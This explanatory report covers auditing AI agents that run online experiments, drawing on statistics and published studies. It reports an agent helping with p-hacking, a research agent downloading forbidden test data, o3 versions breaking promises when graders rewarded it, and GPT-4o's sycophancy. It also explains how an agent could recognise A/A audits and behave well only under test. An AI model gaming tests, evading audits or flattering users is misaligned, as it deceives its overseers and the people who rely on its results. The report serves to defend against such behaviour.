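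The eight launches on the main feed raised the time people spent in the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two, in local services, added more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue. These totals probably include some luck. If none of the 100 tested ideas had worked, testing each once at the 5% level would still have produced two or three significant gains. The system also requires a minimum effect for a KEEP, which removes some false winners but inflates the measured effects of the rest.

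A person still has to create each experiment on the testing platform and authorise its wider release. The platform restricts which settings an agent may change and tries each new configuration on a small scale before extending it. These limits protect users against sudden failures, but they do less to ensure that the verdict is right, because the Evaluation Agent has considerable freedom in how it reaches one.

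### The freedom in AgentX's verdicts

The Evaluation Agent can choose between statistical methods. It prefers CUPED, which reduces noise by subtracting the part of each user's result that their earlier behaviour predicts. If the data do not suit CUPED, it uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group has changed since before the test, or compares the groups directly. The engineers have a sound reason for allowing this choice, since CUPED does not work without records from before the test.

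Each of the three methods is valid if someone picks it in advance. But if the agent reports whichever method looks best, its chance of showing a gain from a useless change rises from 2.5% to about 5%, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between users' behaviour before and during the test. The fallback is harmless if it depends only on which data are available. To make sure of that, the company could have the platform choose the method or print all three results.

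When data are missing, the agent shortens or shifts the observation window. The engineers reasonably do not want it to treat an incomplete query as a result. But shifting the window can become a search for a week with good results, like the one experimenters at Meta asked for. The data may also be missing because the treatment broke the logging. A safe rule would move the window by a fixed number of days for both groups, regardless of the outcomes.

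Three other choices make the guardrails more lenient. The engineers defend these choices as ways to avoid rejecting good ideas, which Spotify's calculations show is a real risk.

Each part of the business has its own guardrails, and a few apply everywhere. A change to the main feed, for example, does not have to pass every test that applies to advertising or live streams. This keeps the number of guardrails small, but it also means a team's change can harm another part of the app without failing the guardrails it is tested against. Airbnb's system was meant to prevent this.

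The guardrails also feed into a composite score, a weighted sum of several business goals. A fall in one metric does not automatically block a change, which makes the score less sensitive to noise in any single measurement but also lets a gain in one metric offset harm in another. Suppose the score is the percentage change in watch time minus 0.1 times the percentage change in complaints. A change that raises watch time by 0.5% and complaints by 4% scores 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 and passes. After ten such launches, each with a passing score, watch time would be up about 5% and complaints about 48%.

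Written weights help a company make the trade-offs it has to make more consistently than ad hoc judgment does. But an agent that tries hundreds of ideas will tend to find harms that the weights penalize only lightly. A separate limit on each serious harm, enforced regardless of any gain, would prevent the worst trade-offs.

Most thresholds prompt a review instead of blocking the launch. Severe harm blocks a change, moderate harm sends it to a reviewer, and some metrics are only for observation. A change with moderate harm can still launch if its benefit is large enough. The engineers argue against automatically rejecting good ideas because of noisy metrics, and a reviewer may know things that the metrics don't capture.

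But the exception is statistically flawed, because the winner's curse exaggerates the gain but not the harm. The trade will usually look better to the reviewer than it is. The reviewer may also simply accept the agent's case, as most of the experts did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial. The instructions are stricter for experiments that run on both of Kuaishou's apps, where a guardrail violation on either app rules out a KEEP.

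In one of the engineers' own examples, the Brainstorm Agent proposed promoting videos that people share, save or replay. The first version raised watch time by 0.021%, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023% and usage among 18- to 30-year-olds fell by 0.032%. The Evaluation Agent judged the gain unreliable and the idea too noisy. A second version, which ignored low scores and adjusted the boost to how active each user was, raised watch time by 0.071%.

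The agent was right not to launch the first version, but the account gives no uncertainty intervals for any of these figures, so the small declines that shaped the redesign may have been noise. It describes the guardrails in the second test as stable but gives no results for active devices or younger users. A fall of 0.02% would matter little by itself, but a system that launches several changes a week could accumulate many such falls.

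### Small harms that add up

Suppose half of the shop's customers return within a month, and each of 20 launches lowers that share by 0.1% of its value. Together they lower it by 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, each launch's test would need 16 million users per group for an 80% chance of detecting that launch's effect. A test comparing customers who had all 20 changes with customers who had none would need only about 41,000 per group to have the same chance of detecting the total effect.

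Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) write in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that missing a true 0.5% fall in revenue costs a company such as Google tens of millions of dollars.

Non-inferiority tests do not solve this, because their margin applies to one change at a time. With a margin of 1%, 20 launches could each stay within the margin and together reduce the metric by up to 18%. The example limit in YouTube's prompt, a 1% rise in one metric, has the same weakness if the agent applies it to each candidate separately.

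These harms may not average out across launches, even if neither the agent nor the company intends them. Suppose the effects of the agent's ideas on customer retention average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, but have a correlation of −0.5 with their effects on sales, so the ideas that raise sales most tend to hurt retention. If the company launches the tenth of ideas with the largest true effects on sales, the average launch lowers retention by about 0.09%, and 20 launches lower it by 1.7%. A person who picked the same ideas would do the same damage, but an agent may reach 20 launches in weeks instead of years.

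A company could limit the total harm allowed across all of the agent's launches, and pause the agent when it reaches that limit. But the harm measured in each test is too noisy to show reliably how close the agent is to the limit, so the company also needs to measure the combined effect of the launches directly.

### A harm that no metric covered

These guardrails work only if someone has thought of the harm beforehand. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

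People ran this launch, not an experimentation agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the launch passed review. The company tested the model on standard sets of questions, then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Results from both looked good, but neither measured sycophancy.

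The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. The A/B test therefore partly measured the kind of feedback the model had been trained to get. People often like agreeable answers, so good ratings could not show whether the answers had become more helpful or only more flattering. The same problem arises when an agent optimises a metric and then uses a similar one as a guardrail.

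OpenAI also suspects that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. If the company had tested each change for sycophancy, it might have found too little to stop any of them, so it would have had to test the combined model as well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company weighed this impression against good test results and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

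OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. A company that lets agents launch changes could adopt the same rule, but it would also need to keep people who try the product before launch and have the authority to stop it. If an agent reads the metrics and people review only a summary of the winning changes, nobody would be able to notice that something felt off.

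## Audits of the agent and its results

Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update because they had used the model themselves and not just read its metrics. An experimentation agent needs similar outside scrutiny. An audit here means a check by a party that does not gain from the result.

By this definition, AgentX's Evaluation Agent does not audit the tests it judges, because it belongs to the same system as the agents that propose the changes, and that system looks better when more changes launch. *AgentX* does describe a trail that an outsider could follow from launch reviews back through the analysis, the live test and the code to the original proposal.

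An auditor can examine the record of what the agent did, the procedure it used, or the effect it claimed. In the shop's checkout test, the auditor might find from the record that the agent started looking for logging faults only after a disappointing result. To test the procedure, the auditor would measure how often the agent declares a winner between two identical pages. To verify the effect, the auditor would check whether purchases rose after the launch.

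### How Meta's agent produces a report

Daley and colleagues designed Meta's ABTest Agent so that the language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every number the agent reports. The agent has 97 skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. Of these, 52 help establish whether a result can be trusted, for example by checking how users were assigned or diagnosing a fault. However, 45% of requests just ask for results.

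Suppose a team asks for a report on its experiment every morning. The agent then works in four steps:

1. It loads the skill for fetching results and checks which dates have data.
2. It requests results for those dates through command-line tools. The tools reject dates outside the experiment's lifetime and skip dates that the platform has excluded.
3. It fetches the platform's existing verdicts on the health of the experiment, as its system prompt requires for every request for results.
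4. It fills in a report template.

A separate tool releases the report only if every section has content and every table and figure links to the output of the analysis code. Otherwise the model must repair the report.

Early versions of the agent wrote their own Python code to reach Meta's systems, which was slow and caused many errors. The agent can still use Python for unusual analyses, where it presumably has the most freedom over what it computes.

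The release check traces each number to its source but doesn't show why someone asked for it. A report on only the best seven days of a 14-day test could pass because every figure would be traceable. Meta therefore also audits sessions after they end, looking for requests or suggestions to search metrics and time windows for a significant result, exclude data after seeing the results, or extend a running test because of its results so far.

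Daley and colleagues report that their controls fail when the model does not load the right skill, because it then never follows that skill's instructions and nothing signals the omission. The controls also failed when the agent answered questions on an internal forum. It was markedly less accurate there, with no template to fill and no output to link to. The agent's eagerness to help led to the p-hacking sessions that prompted the audit.

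They give no figures for how many such searches the session audit finds or misses. The audit could easily miss a search spread over several sessions, because an experimenter who asks about one week per session never makes a request that looks suspicious on its own. The auditor should therefore read all the sessions about an experiment together.

### How much full logs help an auditor

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how useful a good record is to an auditor. Their research agent saves its queries, code, data and reasoning at every step. They took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked a separate AI auditor to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

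The auditor's score was F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of flagged claims that had been altered. With the full record, an auditor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 out of 1. With only the final report, it scored 0.268. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667, so the report alone was of little use.

The organisation of the record also mattered. Auditors did worse with the records of two other research agents. For one of these agents, an altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

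Queen and colleagues then gave people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four people had the paper and the code, and four others also had the full record and an AI auditor to question. In the second group, 14 of 33 findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the first. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own system, but the difference is large.

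These experiments put false statements into reports whose underlying records were correct, so the auditor could find each error by comparing the two. Metric shopping may leave no mismatch between a report and its records.

The tests by Luo and colleagues come closer to this problem. Full logs and code made their auditor more accurate overall, but the results were weaker for selective reporting of experiments. The auditor caught 67% of those cases, up from 32% with the paper alone, and wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects. If 50 of a company's 1,000 reports involved selective reporting, an auditor with those error rates would flag about 290 reports, only about 34 of them correctly. A company should therefore treat a flag only as a reason to look more closely.

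### Tracing a decision to its inputs

An audit of the record can also trace a decision to its inputs. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, using faulty computer chips that produce wrong numbers without an error message. They saved the correct and the faulty numbers from the same point in a calculation, gave each set to the same agent, and compared what the agent read, cited and concluded.

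In one task, the agent had to judge a claim about how brain cells die. In both runs it correctly answered that the claim was supported, but it cited a different sentence each time, and neither sentence supported the claim. An auditor who compared only the answers would have missed the faulty citations.

Such changes were uncommon. The researchers focused on cases in which the fault had already altered the agent's search results. They tested 27 such cases on each of two small language models. Seven showed the same change in evidence in all eight repeats, and those seven involved only two claims. In a set of runs that the researchers had not selected this way, the faulty numbers caused no more variation than rerunning the agent.

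Their other main result comes from an agent that was deciding which drug candidates to test for heart risks. Faulty scores changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the file of scores after the agent had read it corrected none of them, but returning the agent to its state before it read the file and giving it verified scores corrected all 39.

The shop could use the same method if its payment provider restored missing orders after the agent had read the incomplete data. Correcting the table might not be enough, because the agent's earlier conclusions would still be in its history. The shop should restart the agent from a state saved before it read the data, run it once with the old data and once with the corrected data, and compare the days it excludes, the metrics it opens and its verdict. It should also run the agent twice on identical data to see how much its choices vary without the correction.

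Queen and colleagues made a repair of this kind. An audit agent found that their research agent had downloaded hidden test data despite an instruction to avoid it, and identified the round when this happened. They returned to the end of the previous round, blocked the download and reran the later work.

### A/A tests that include the agent

An auditor can test the agent's procedure without reading any logs, by giving it experiments in which nothing works. Companies already run A/A tests, which show both groups the same version, to check their platforms. These tests usually apply a fixed analysis to a fixed metric, so they would not reveal an agent that shops for metrics. A test of the whole pipeline lets the agent make all its usual choices:

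1. The auditor takes the data from 200 past experiments and randomly reassigns the users to treatment and control, so that any difference between the groups is due to chance.
2. A fresh copy of the agent receives each dataset with its normal prompt, tools and memory. The data arrive day by day, so the agent can stop early or ask for more.
3. The auditor counts how often the agent declares an effect.

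At the 5% level, 200 runs should give about 10 false winners, counting differences in either direction. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of that number is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

Thirty false winners from an agent would be 6.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A sound procedure would produce at least that many in fewer than one in ten million such audits.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) shuffled language models' names 200 times on each of four benchmarks to test a method for comparing the models. The method gave at least one false finding in 5% to 7% of the shuffles, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%.

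An audit of 200 runs can expose a badly biased agent but will often miss a slightly biased one. If an agent has a false positive rate of 8% because it looks at its results twice, the audit will detect the excess only slightly more than half the time. With 1,000 runs, this agent would be expected to produce 80 false winners and a sound one 50, a gap of more than four standard deviations.

Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated trials were in effect a test of this kind, though their prompt encouraged the agents to find something. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used more neutral questions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each dataset, they ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled, which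 destroys any relationship between the columns.

They accepted a yes only if the agent's average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and its answers on the two versions were clearly different. They measured the similarity of the answers by their overlap,

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

where f_real and f_shuffled describe how often the agent gives each answer x on the real and the shuffled data. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The researchers set the limit at 0.2, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

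Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, about Californian schools, had an average answer of 55.8 but an overlap of 0.28, so the agent's yes was not clearly distinguishable from its response to noise. A single run could still produce a yes for any of the eleven datasets.

The agent sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled data. In the cases that Rewolinski and colleagues inspected, it had either misunderstood statistical significance (an inherited error) or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value (biased search). They also asked a supervising agent how often a repeat of each analysis would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, the supervisor's estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true frequency, so asking an AI how reliable an analysis is cannot replace rerunning it.

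An agent that never declares a winner would pass every A/A test, so the auditor should add a known lift to some of the datasets and check that the agent finds it.

### If the agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell an A/A test from a real one could follow the rules in the A/A test and search freely in the real one. In Højmark and colleagues' study, late-stage versions of o3 broke a promise far more often when they had learned that the grader rewarded doing so, which suggests that a model could adapt to an audit in this way.

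Suppose an agent's actual false positive rate is 15%. If it recognises none of the 200 A/A tests, it should produce about 30 false winners. If it recognises half of them and behaves well on those, it should still produce about 20, which is more than three standard deviations above the 10 expected from a sound agent. If it recognises all of them and behaves well throughout, it will produce about 10 and look sound.

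The agent may easily recognize that data has been shuffled. For example, shuffling every column separately can create customers who bought something before their first visit. An auditor can avoid such impossible records by shuffling only the group labels, but the agent may still recognize the data if it remembers the original experiment.

A live A/A test is harder for the agent to spot. The agent submits a real page, and the platform secretly shows the old page to both groups for two weeks before the real test starts. The agent must not be able to see which page users receive or measure clicks on buttons that exist only on the new page. This uses traffic and delays good changes, so a company would do it only occasionally. The auditor can also compare the logs of real and A/A tests. If the agent tries 40 analyses in real tests and only three in A/A tests, it is probably behaving differently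 on purpose or responding to a clue in the data.

### Checking the claimed effect

An auditor can check a winning variant by rerunning the experiment on new users, which does not depend on logs or on the agent's good behaviour in a test. The third strategy from Kuaishou's A/B Agent would be a good candidate for a rerun, because Jiang and colleagues report a 2.9% gain with an interval that only just excludes zero.

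If a rerun of the same size showed no significant gain, that would not prove the first result was false. The rerun has about a 62% chance of showing a significant gain if the true lift is 2.9%, and only a 12% chance if the true lift is 1%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 1% lift, Kuaishou would need about 13 times as much data.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive. That is a strong objection to rerunning every winner, but a company can estimate how much its agent exaggerates on average by rerunning a random sample. In the checkout example, one test measures the lift with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, while the average of 30 reruns of that size has a standard error of about 0.25 points. If the original tests showed an average lift of 3% and the reruns showed 1%, the exaggeration would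 be obvious. The company has to draw the sample itself, because the agent could pick the winners most likely to replicate.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a check that uses past experiments. It estimates how much a company would have gained in total by applying a given decision rule to all of them, using one part of the data to choose each winner and another to measure its effect. An auditor could give the agent data from half the users in each past test, let it choose a winner, and measure that winner on the other half. This needs no new traffic, and the winner's curse does not inflate the measured gain.

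Independent reanalysis takes even less work. An analyst recalculates the result from the registered plan and the raw records, without seeing the agent's report. In a simple A/B test, the analyst's figure should be almost identical to the agent's, so any gap needs an explanation. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim based on existing data should come with the best attempt to refute it. They argue that agents have made such attempts nearly effortless.

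A critic can also be biased. Balani and Panda's brutally critical model, for example, dismissed a real effect. The company should therefore judge a critic by the specific flaws it finds rather than by its verdict. Reanalysis also cannot correct for bad luck in the assignment, because every analyst uses the same data.

### Holdback groups

A holdback group stays on the old version while everyone else receives the new changes, so a company can compare the sum of its claimed gains with the actual gain. Spotify's *Holdout group* gives a typical size of 1% to 5% of users. Etsy keeps a small part of its traffic out of all experiments for a quarter.

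The best-known published result comes from Airbnb. According to GrowthBook, which sells testing software, the gains from Airbnb's successful experiments added up to twice the gain measured with a holdback group. A statistical correction for the winner's curse lowered the sum to 1.3 times the holdback figure, removing about 70% of the excess. The rest may have come from effects that faded or from changes whose effects overlapped.

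Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated a similar gap for tests at Amazon in 2023 without a holdback group. The method pulls each measured effect towards the average effect of all the tests:

corrected effect = ω × measured effect + (1 − ω) × average effect, with ω = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the true effects across tests and τ² is the variance due to noise in the test being corrected. The noisier the test, the more the correction moves its result towards the average. Across all launches, the corrected gain was 59% smaller than the sum of the measured gains.

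The correction also changed which teams looked best. One product group had claimed a slightly smaller gain than three others, but its corrected gain was larger than any of theirs. A company that compares agents by their claimed gains could likewise reward the one with the noisiest tests. Kessler's method relies on an assumption about how true effects are distributed, and past tests of people's ideas may be a poor guide to the effects of an agent's ideas. Measuring gains with a holdback group doesn't require this assumption.

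In the shop, about 1.3 million new visitors arrive in 90 days, and a 5% holdback group would contain about 64,000 of them. The estimate of the total gain would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the agent's claimed gains add up to 20% and the holdback comparison shows 8%, the true gain is probably between 5.6% and 10.4%, which is at most about half of what the agent claimed. While the comparison runs, the shop must keep the old version working, and it loses about 0.4% of its purchases because 5% of visitors miss an 8% gain.

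Kuaishou has tested a whole agent in a similar way. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes a one-month experiment on the company's shopping platform. An agent adjusted the strategies for 2.5% of traffic, while the control group kept the strategies set by hand. This comparison measures the combined effect of the agent's changes, including any overlap between them. It would be an audit if someone other than the system's builders ran it.

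A holdback comparison does not reveal which change the agent exaggerated. It can also confirm a false gain if the holdback users share a market with everyone else. If the ride-hailing company gives its discount to 95% of riders and holds back 5%, the riders with the discount will still book 22% more rides each than the riders without it, although the total number of rides stays at 800. The company would have to hold back whole cities instead.

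### AI auditors and shared blind spots

People cannot read every log, so most audits of the record will depend on AI. An auditor built on the same model as the agent may accept the same bad arguments. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) looked for this problem by having models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each audit the same 40 runs by AI agents. All 120 verdicts agreed, and none reported misconduct. The three auditors also caught the cheating in all five other runs where the researchers already knew of it.

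This is some evidence against favouritism towards a related model, but weaker evidence against shared blind spots. The auditors' instructions listed four kinds of cheating that matched those in the known cases, so the experiment did not test whether the auditors would notice a new kind. All three models approved the 40 runs, which could mean that the runs were clean or that the models all missed the same problem. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that even human auditors with full transcripts did little better than chance at detecting deliberately hidden flaws.

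*RSI-Master* (2026) describes a sensible way to audit agents that improve AI models. An AI auditor reads the logs of every run, and human experts recheck each violation it reports. A run with a confirmed violation loses its score but still counts as an attempt, so an agent cannot improve its success rate by having its failures disqualified.

The experts recheck only what the AI reports, so they don't find the problems it misses. A company should also have people read a random sample of the sessions that the AI passed. If they find no problem in 300 such sessions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the sessions the AI passed contain a problem they would recognise.

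### What each audit catches and misses

| Audit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | Requests for p-hacking, late exclusions, reports that contradict the record | Attempts outside the logs, well-hidden flaws |
| Decision tracing | Decisions that depend on a faulty or irrelevant input | Faults in inputs that nobody thought to vary |
| A/A tests with the agent | Peeking, metric shopping and invalid tests, even if unlogged | Agents that recognise the test, novelty effects, interference |
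| Independent reanalysis | Coding errors, unplanned exclusions, favourable choices of method | Bad luck in the assignment, novelty effects, interference |
| Rerun of winners | False discoveries, inflated estimates | Interference, and novelty effects if the rerun is as short as the original |
| Holdback group | Inflated totals, fading effects, changes that overlap | Which change was at fault, interference within a shared market |

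Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. If an agent can download user-level data and analyse them elsewhere, the log may show only one download followed by one excellent result. The company can prevent much of this by keeping the data on the platform and recording every query. A/A tests and reruns also help because they measure the outcome of a search even if nobody recorded the search.

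None of these audits checks whether the experiment used the right metric. An agent could increase clicks on the payment button without increasing purchases. It could still pass the audits, with every number traceable, a normal false positive rate and a gain confirmed by a holdback group. Someone who understands the business has to review the choice of metric, preferably before the test starts.

Most of these checks are cheap enough to use routinely. Software can scan every session, and 200 A/A runs on stored data would cost about $340 at the $1.68 per run that Gunsilius and colleagues paid for their comparison set. Reruns and holdback groups use real traffic, so the company should reserve them for a random sample of winners and for changes where a mistake would do serious harm. The company should repeat the A/A tests whenever the agent's model, prompt or tools change, because a good result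 for one version may not apply to the next.
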